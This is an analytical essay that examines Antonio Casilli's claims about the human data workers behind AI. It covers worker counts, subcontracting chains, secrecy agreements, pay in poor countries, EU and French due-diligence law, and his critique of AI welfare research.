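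Casilli's statement that AI systems cannot train or check themselves is therefore too strong, at least for mathematics and programming. It is more convincing for questions without a checkable answer, such as whether a letter of condolence has the right tone. DeepSeek itself used a model of human preferences for general requests.

Some raters have already lost their jobs. *Wired* reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, had dismissed more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products. It also reported that internal documents suggested GlobalLogic was using raters to train a system to rate answers automatically. The same month, according to *Business Insider*, Elon Musk's xAI laid off about 500 data annotators. But xAI announced that it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. Sama's layoffs in 2026 are weaker evidence of automation, because they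 followed the loss of one client.

Firms that recruit specialists have grown quickly. Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other professionals to train models, reached a valuation of $10 billion in October 2025. This may be because stronger models make fewer mistakes that an untrained rater can spot. Almost anyone can tell that an answer about eggs is off topic because it discusses poultry farming, but it takes a lawyer to notice that a contract lacks a necessary clause.

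### Casilli on the specialists

Casilli doubts that this shift is as large as it looks. In *Behind every algorithm*, an interview for the Institut Polytechnique's magazine, he says that the specialists companies have recruited since ChatGPT remain a small minority, and that the industry publicizes them to impress investors. Most data workers, he says, still do fragmented work for low pay.

The Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) gives him some support. Its reporters collected more than 5,770 job advertisements that Mindrift, a platform for "AI tutors", posted between March and July 2025. They covered 62 countries but had only 238 different titles, some of which described the same job. Mindrift did not promise work, and a South African tutor, identified as Tasneem, spent much of her time refreshing her screen. To join one project, workers had to post an elephant emoji before the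 places ran out. When Mindrift announced in July that its chat server had 10,000 members, Tasneem said there was "definitely not enough work for 10,000 people". Mindrift told the reporters it needed a large pool because most contributors worked only a few hours a week.

Casilli called the recruitment "a communications operation", since investors read LinkedIn too. He also said highly educated data workers were nothing new. Over ten years, his team had met people with master's degrees and doctorates who were training simple image recognition systems. The degrees of the InstructGPT and WebGPT contractors confirm that companies used educated raters before ChatGPT came out. Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told the Pulitzer Center that annotators with PhDs are paid like everybody else.

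But a physicist needs the degree to correct a model's physics, not to draw boxes around dogs. DiPLab would also have trouble finding people who do specialist work, because a lawyer hired to correct contracts has little reason to be on the micro-work platforms where it posts its questionnaires. Casilli may well be right that there are few specialists, but a small number of well-paid people could still account for a large share of what AI companies spend on human feedback, and of its effect on their models. The advertisements don't settle this, because they show how many people a platform wants to sign up, not how many it pays.

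### Counting the workers

The same problem affects the worldwide figures. In 2023 Casilli told Leiderfarb that, according to a World Bank estimate, 435 million people, or 12% of the global workforce, worked on platforms to generate data for AI. He compared this with 28 to 30 million engineers, data scientists and similar professionals.

The World Bank report *Working without Borders* (Datta and Chen, 2023) estimated the size of a broader group: everyone who does paid work through an online platform and delivers it over the internet. That work includes labeling images, but also designing logos, translating, giving legal advice and developing software, so some of the professionals in Casilli's comparison may be counted on both sides. Datta and Chen estimated 154 million workers from platform records and web traffic, and 435 million from an online survey in 17 countries. The survey total includes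 everyone who did such work as a secondary or marginal activity. More than half of the workers surveyed spent less than 10 hours a week on it.

A later note in the same series, the World Bank's *Can Poor, Vulnerable, and Low-Skilled Workers Also Access Digital Jobs?*, narrows the figure to micro-workers. About 36% of survey respondents did micro-work, some alongside freelancing. That share is 156 million people if the total is 435 million, or about 55 million using the lower estimate. Even this is too broad for data work, because the note counts liking social media posts, commenting on blogs and filling in market research surveys as micro-work. It attributes the growth of micro-work largely to AI, but its source for this is the 2020 paper by Tubaro, Casilli and Coville.

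By August 2026 Casilli had become more careful. He told Democracy Now! that the World Bank's range was vague and that he was "a bit suspicious" of it. He said the number was probably 160 million in 2021 and had risen since. He did not name a source, but his figure is very close to one in *How Many Online Workers are there in the World?* (Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany, 2021). The paper estimated that online freelancing platforms had 163 million registered profiles, of which only about 19 million had ever obtained work. Allowing for people with profiles on several platforms reduces the 19 million to about 10 million.

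| Estimate | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 163 million | Registered profiles on online freelancing platforms | Kässi and colleagues |
| 19 million | Profiles that had ever obtained work | Kässi and colleagues |
| 5 million | Profiles with at least 10 projects or $1,000 in earnings | Kässi and colleagues |
| 154 million | Registered online gig workers, each counted once | Datta and Chen |
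| 435 million | Online gig workers, including secondary and marginal ones | Datta and Chen |
| 156 million | Micro-workers among the 435 million | World Bank |

None of these figures counts data workers alone, and they don't form a trend. The two based on registrations, 163 million and 154 million, are nearly the same, and the jump to 435 million comes from a different method. Registrations did grow before those two estimates, since an earlier study put them at about 50 million in 2015. But Kässi and colleagues found that completed work had grown much less than the number of accounts, as one would expect if many new recruits were, like Tasneem, waiting for tasks.

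## Subcontracting, pay and secrecy, and what Casilli wants done

Workers who get tasks often cannot tell who ordered them. In Casilli and Kill's interview, Casilli described a case his team had learned about from someone who worked on a voice assistant for Microsoft. Microsoft approached a Chinese platform to recruit micro-workers. That platform turned to a Japanese staffing platform, which passed the job to its subcontractor in Spain, and the Spanish company signed contracts with workers in France. At least five platforms took part, since some only broker the work while others recruit people, pay them or host the tasks.

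Every contract in this chain makes it harder to say who is responsible for the workers. Microsoft wants the recordings checked, but its agreement is with the Chinese platform, so it can say it never hired anyone in France. The Chinese platform has bought labor from a Japanese company and may not know where the workers live. The Japanese company has no contract with them either. The Spanish company does, but it has little say over Microsoft's budget or deadlines. If a week's pay goes missing, the Spanish company could blame the payment platform or say the Japanese company hasn't paid it, and the worker has no contract with anyone further up the chain. Casilli raised these legal questions with Leiderfarb. If a German company recruits micro-workers in the Philippines, does it owe them the German or the Filipino minimum wage? Which country's courts would hear a dispute, and whose law would apply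 to a strike?

Casilli has only one worker's account of the Microsoft chain, and the intermediaries are unnamed. Press reports support parts of it. Documents leaked to Vice showed contractors doing repetitive work to improve how Microsoft's assistant Cortana interpreted speech. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Shared Cortana, Skype Recordings in China With Few Protections* cites a *Guardian* interview with a former contractor who had reviewed thousands of recordings on his own laptop in Beijing. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Says It ‘Listens’ to Conversations Only With Permission*, the company told Vice that its contractors listened only with users' consent. That reply does not address who employed the contractors. None of these reports confirms the route through Japan and Spain. A shorter chain is easier to document. Tubaro and colleagues noted in 2020 that the German platform Clickworker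 supplied workers to Microsoft's UHRS platform.

Casilli calls such networks of platforms, subcontractors and freelancers "deep labor", a term that also appears in the 2024 report for The Left. These networks are not necessarily worse for workers than a simple marketplace. In *Disembedded or Deeply Embedded?*, Tubaro compares platforms that only match buyers with sellers, and leave workers on their own, with platforms that are part of outsourcing chains. She finds that the chains constrain workers more tightly but also reward them better.

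A client can end subcontracted workers' jobs even though it never employed them. Casilli notes on his blog that more than 2,000 content moderators in Barcelona lost their jobs when Meta ended its contract with Telus International.

### Hidden work and inconspicuous production

Casilli objects to calling data workers "invisible", a word that suggests nobody happens to notice them. He told Democracy Now! that AI companies hide them on purpose, because they are "the secret ingredient of AI itself".

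The shoplifting cameras that relied on people in Madagascar fit this description. So does a remark quoted in *Portraits of micro-workers* (Tubaro and Casilli, 2020), in which a French entrepreneur mocked competitors for having made Madagascar "the French AI leader". But Tubaro and colleagues found that AI companies were often "unwilling or unable" to disclose their use of human workers, and only the unwilling companies are hiding them. A manager who buys labeled data through three intermediaries may not know who labeled them. Workers can also be unaware of what their work is for. Most of the French workers who corrected automated transcriptions of receipts and invoices thought they were helping an accountancy company, and only a few understood that engineers would use the corrections to improve an AI system.

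In *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, Casilli (2025) also borrows the phrase "inconspicuous production" from the legal scholar Jethro Lieberman, who used it in 1970 for the routine chores that make up much of any job. A lawyer files papers as well as appearing before a judge, and a cook spends far longer chopping than ringing the bell when a dish is ready. "Invisible work" usually refers to a whole undervalued occupation, such as housework, whereas Casilli means the unnoticed part of every occupation. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, that part includes training, research and sorting out payment problems.

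Unlike deliberate hiding, this helps to explain low earnings. If a platform pays 10 cents for a one-minute task, the pay looks like $6 an hour. But a worker who spends two minutes looking for tasks for every minute of paid work earns only $2 an hour. The lawyer's filing is just as inconspicuous, but a salary covers it. The harm therefore comes from piece rates that leave out part of the job, and an employer could fix it by paying for working time.

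Casilli also uses the idea against forecasts of mass unemployment. He argues that forecasters can list only the tasks they notice, so they mistake the conspicuous part of a job for the whole. He adds that the less formal the know-how, the harder it is to automate, and cites a 2020 paper on GPT-3 to suggest that a model will more readily give the natural logarithm of π than the number of feet that fit in a shoe. Today's chatbots answer both questions, so the example no longer shows that inconspicuous work is safe from automation, though his point about what forecasters overlook still holds.

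### Secrecy agreements

In a 2026 interview with Democracy Now!, Casilli gave three explanations for the secrecy agreements that data workers sign. Companies do not want competitors to learn about a model before it is on the market. They also want to hide the workers, so that even a worker who is asked will deny doing data work for AI. Finally, they want to keep workers from discussing their tasks with each other. Designers justify this by saying that workers who do so might coordinate their answers and bias the data. Casilli thinks it also keeps workers from realizing that they do the same kind of work and belong to one class.

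Protecting an unreleased product is a legitimate reason for secrecy, but it does not justify silence about wages or about a product that has been on sale for years. The worry that workers will bias one another's judgments is also legitimate, within narrow limits. If four of five people copy the fifth's judgment that a passage is abusive, the client gets one opinion instead of five. A company can prevent this by forbidding workers to discuss an item until everyone has labeled it, without stopping them from discussing their pay or their nightmares. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors even had a shared chat room for their questions. Companies have no comparable justification for hiding the workers for its own sake.

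Casilli left one good reason for secrecy out of this list, although he had described it to Kill in 2024. Data workers may handle medical records or national defense material. In every country where his team observed work, it found that some sensitive tasks were done only on protected premises, with intercoms, cameras and sometimes armored doors. But a confidentiality agreement written to protect patients can specify the information it covers, whereas the one Faustine Makira signed in Kenya kept her from naming even her clients.

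Casilli thinks technology companies treat couriers, labelers and people who post videos as unrelated groups out of the same wish to divide workers. In his article on Uber, he argues that this confuses regulators and prevents solidarity. He also reports that lawyers and police harassed his film crew in Kenya to keep it from speaking to union leaders.

### What the work pays

Casilli's figures for pay come from different years and cover very different arrangements, from occasional tasks at home to a job in an office.

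| Place | Pay | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | €22 a month on average; up to €2,000 for a few people | 2018 survey | Tubaro and Casilli |
| Venezuela | A few cents per task | Interview, January 2024 | Casilli and Kill |
| Madagascar, established companies | Up to €90 a month, sometimes €100 | Interview, January 2024 | Casilli and Kill |
| Madagascar, house with ChatGPT-related tasks | About $120 according to the company; food according to some workers | Interview, 2023 | Leiderfarb |
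| DiPLab's studies in rich, middle-income and poor countries | $6 to about $120 a month | Article, October 2025 | Casilli |

The last range cannot cover every individual, because some people in France earned far more than $120. Casilli also told Kill that Venezuelans earned $5 to $8 a day on average and could double their pay with micro-work. Doubling $8 a day would mean earning about $175 from micro-work over 22 working days, which is also above $120. The range probably describes typical earnings in different places. It leaves out hours, so it does not show whether someone on $6 a month is badly paid or rarely works.

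Low average pay can hide differences between workers on the same platform. Many platforms award points for speed and quality, and workers with more points get better tasks from clients who actually pay. Casilli says that mothers who can work only a few hours a week rarely collect enough points to qualify for these tasks. This matters in France, where 56% of the workers surveyed were women and many did tasks alongside childcare and a part-time job.

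Casilli told Leiderfarb that the company in Madagascar with the ChatGPT-related tasks operated from a house and boasted of paying well. He said a chart at the entrance showed what workers would earn, in beans, for each target they reached, and some workers confirmed that the company did pay them in beans.

Casilli's accounts of how often workers are paid in food instead of money have varied. In 2026 he told Democracy Now! that his team had found "at least one instance" of a company in Madagascar that paid in sugar, rice, beans and other food. The *Hearing Report* (2025) of Spain's Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, which the Spanish labor ministry set up, summarizes his testimony and says that workers in Madagascar received no money "in many cases". That wording may be the committee's rather than his. The details he has given support the claim for only one company.

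### Is it good pay by local standards?

Defenders of outsourcing often point out that such work can pay as much as people would otherwise earn locally, or more, and Casilli's own evidence partly supports them. The established companies in Madagascar paid only slightly less than the average wage. In Venezuela, pay in dollars or cryptocurrency was attractive because the local currency was losing value daily.

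Casilli accepts the comparison but rejects the conclusion. He told Kill that small sums make a difference because living conditions are so precarious, and that AI companies take advantage of this. Near-average pay in Madagascar is not enough to live on in Antananarivo, where prices are higher. Many workers have degrees, so their pay is low for their skills, and he thinks it is also low for the value they add. He does not call this slavery, although his book's Italian title means "slaves of the click". He told Leiderfarb that the workers are free citizens who choose the work, but asked how free a choice can be in a country where 80% of people live below the poverty line.

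In his fieldwork, Casilli also found that in some Venezuelan families, a father would do tasks first, then hand over to his daughter and later to the grandmother. If three people produce one income, comparing it with one local wage makes the work look better paid than it is. Free electricity and computers from the state also lowered the cost of the work, so the Venezuelan government was in effect subsidizing foreign AI companies.

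The defense is still right that many workers would be worse off if the contracts disappeared, as the labelers in Nairobi told their managers. That is a good argument against boycotts but not against higher pay. Whether clients could pay more depends on their budgets and on how much the intermediaries keep. Casilli gives no figures for the value a typical worker adds.

### Three proposals and the law

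In November 2023 Casilli and a group of legal specialists published *IA : trois mesures urgentes pour protéger les travailleurs de la donnée* ("AI: three urgent measures to protect data workers") in the French newspaper *Libération*. They treat AI as one more global supply chain, like those that produce clothes or phones. On this view, governments don't need a new theory of AI to regulate it, because the United Nations already adopted principles on business and human rights in 2011.

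The article calls on governments to set clear duties for companies and ensure that victims can go to court. It suggests that the EU's AI Act, then under negotiation, could make producers, importers and professional users of AI responsible for the working conditions behind it. It also calls on companies to identify and reduce risks to workers throughout their supply chains, and urges French unions to use a law that already allows them to go to court.

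The EU did not take up the suggestion about the AI Act. The version it adopted in 2024 treats labeling as a matter of data quality. Developers of high-risk systems must follow sound practices when they annotate and clean data, but they do not have to report how they treat the people who do this work.

Another EU law adopted in 2024, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, requires large companies to look for human rights abuses among their direct and indirect suppliers, and to prevent or end them. In principle, this would cover workers several contracts away from the client. But in early 2026 the EU limited the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in annual turnover. Companies from outside the EU have to comply if their turnover within the EU exceeds €1.5 billion. The EU also postponed compliance until July 2029 and dropped the common rules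 on when victims can claim damages, which leaves that question to national law.

France has had a similar law since 2017. It applies to companies based in France with at least 5,000 employees there or 10,000 worldwide. They must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious abuses at their subsidiaries and at subcontractors and suppliers with whom they have an established relationship. A union can ask a court to enforce this duty, and victims can claim damages for harm that a proper plan would have prevented. After a union sued the postal company La Poste, a Paris appeal court in 2025 upheld an order requiring the company to improve its plan.

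The law would help with some of the examples in the *Libération* article. Capgemini, for which Malagasy workers detected undeclared swimming pools in France, and Teleperformance, whose Colombian employees moderated TikTok, are both large French companies. But the law does not require OpenAI, the best-known example, to check on its contractors in Kenya, because OpenAI is based in the United States.

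Workers inside the EU have more protection, at least on paper. Under the 2024 Platform Work Directive, platform workers count as employees when the facts show that a platform controls their work, unless the platform can prove otherwise. The directive also requires equal protection for people hired through intermediaries, such as the micro-workers at the end of the Microsoft chain. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to put it into national law. An earlier French case shows why this presumption of employment could matter. Casilli told Kill that a court had ordered the micro-work company Click and Walk to declare its workers as employees. He put their number at more than 200,000, while the company claimed more than 700,000. France's highest court for criminal cases overturned the ruling in 2022. The directive covers only work done in the EU, so it does not protect someone who labels images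 in Antananarivo for a French client.

Casilli's later proposals rely less on governments. According to the Spain Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, he recommended outside pressure on companies to meet ethical standards, through projects such as Fairwork, as well as unions, lawsuits and worker-owned platforms. He also supported a scheme for companies to disclose how many AI workers they use, what the workers do and under what conditions. He said none of these would be enough alone. He told Parmentier that the aim was to redistribute value that platforms have kept for themselves. Disclosure may be the most urgent proposal, because unions cannot sue a company over suppliers they don't know about.

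### "AI welfare" and fear as marketing

In September 2025 Casilli attacked the field of AI welfare, or model welfare, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious or otherwise deserve moral consideration. He believes it draws attention away from these workers. *Wired* had published an article that asked whether AI should have the right to strike and join unions. In *The Rank Hypocrisy of “AI Welfare”*, Casilli called the article disinformation and the whole field a "red herring". He argued that companies that resist unions and subcontract traumatic work now want to grant rights to their products. He compared this to Nike asking the public to forget sweatshop workers and think about the rights of sneakers.

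He also argued that the field is not independent. His main example was *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 paper. Several of its authors belonged to Eleos AI, a nonprofit that he says has close ties to the AI company Anthropic. One co-author, Kyle Fish, went to Anthropic. Casilli mistakenly wrote that the paper's lead author now runs Anthropic's welfare research, but Robert Long and Jeff Sebo led the paper. The paper is still connected to Anthropic, which gives readers a reason to check its arguments carefully.

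The paper argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or have interests of their own in the near future, and that companies should start to assess this. Casilli reads it as making the stronger claim that anyone who does not treat language models as feeling beings is no better than someone who harms animals. The comparison with sneakers assumes that computer programs, like shoes, cannot feel pain, but philosophers disagree about whether a program ever could.

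Concern for workers does not exclude concern for AI systems either, since a company could pay its labelers properly and also fund research on machine consciousness. Casilli has a stronger point about priorities, because the suffering of people like Makira is certain and that of chatbots is speculative. It would be a serious objection if concern for chatbots took money or political attention away from workers. But he names no labor law that legislators weakened or abandoned because of AI welfare. It is also not obvious that the idea of AI welfare serves the companies, since a model with rights would be harder to sell, alter or delete.

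He is similarly suspicious of warnings about AI. In 2023 he told Leiderfarb that companies practice "fear-based marketing", in which a producer shows how powerful its tool is by suggesting it may be dangerous. He was speaking mainly about the supposed threat to teachers and journalists. He compared ChatGPT to the pocket calculator, which math teachers had once feared, and hoped people would come to see the chatbot as a tool for managing and completing text. That description is now too narrow, because chatbots can also write and run software.

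Companies may well profit from such warnings about AI, which would give them a reason to exaggerate, but the warnings could still be true. Casilli's suspicion is a reason to look for evidence from people with nothing to sell, including the workers who test these systems, if their secrecy agreements allow them to speak.
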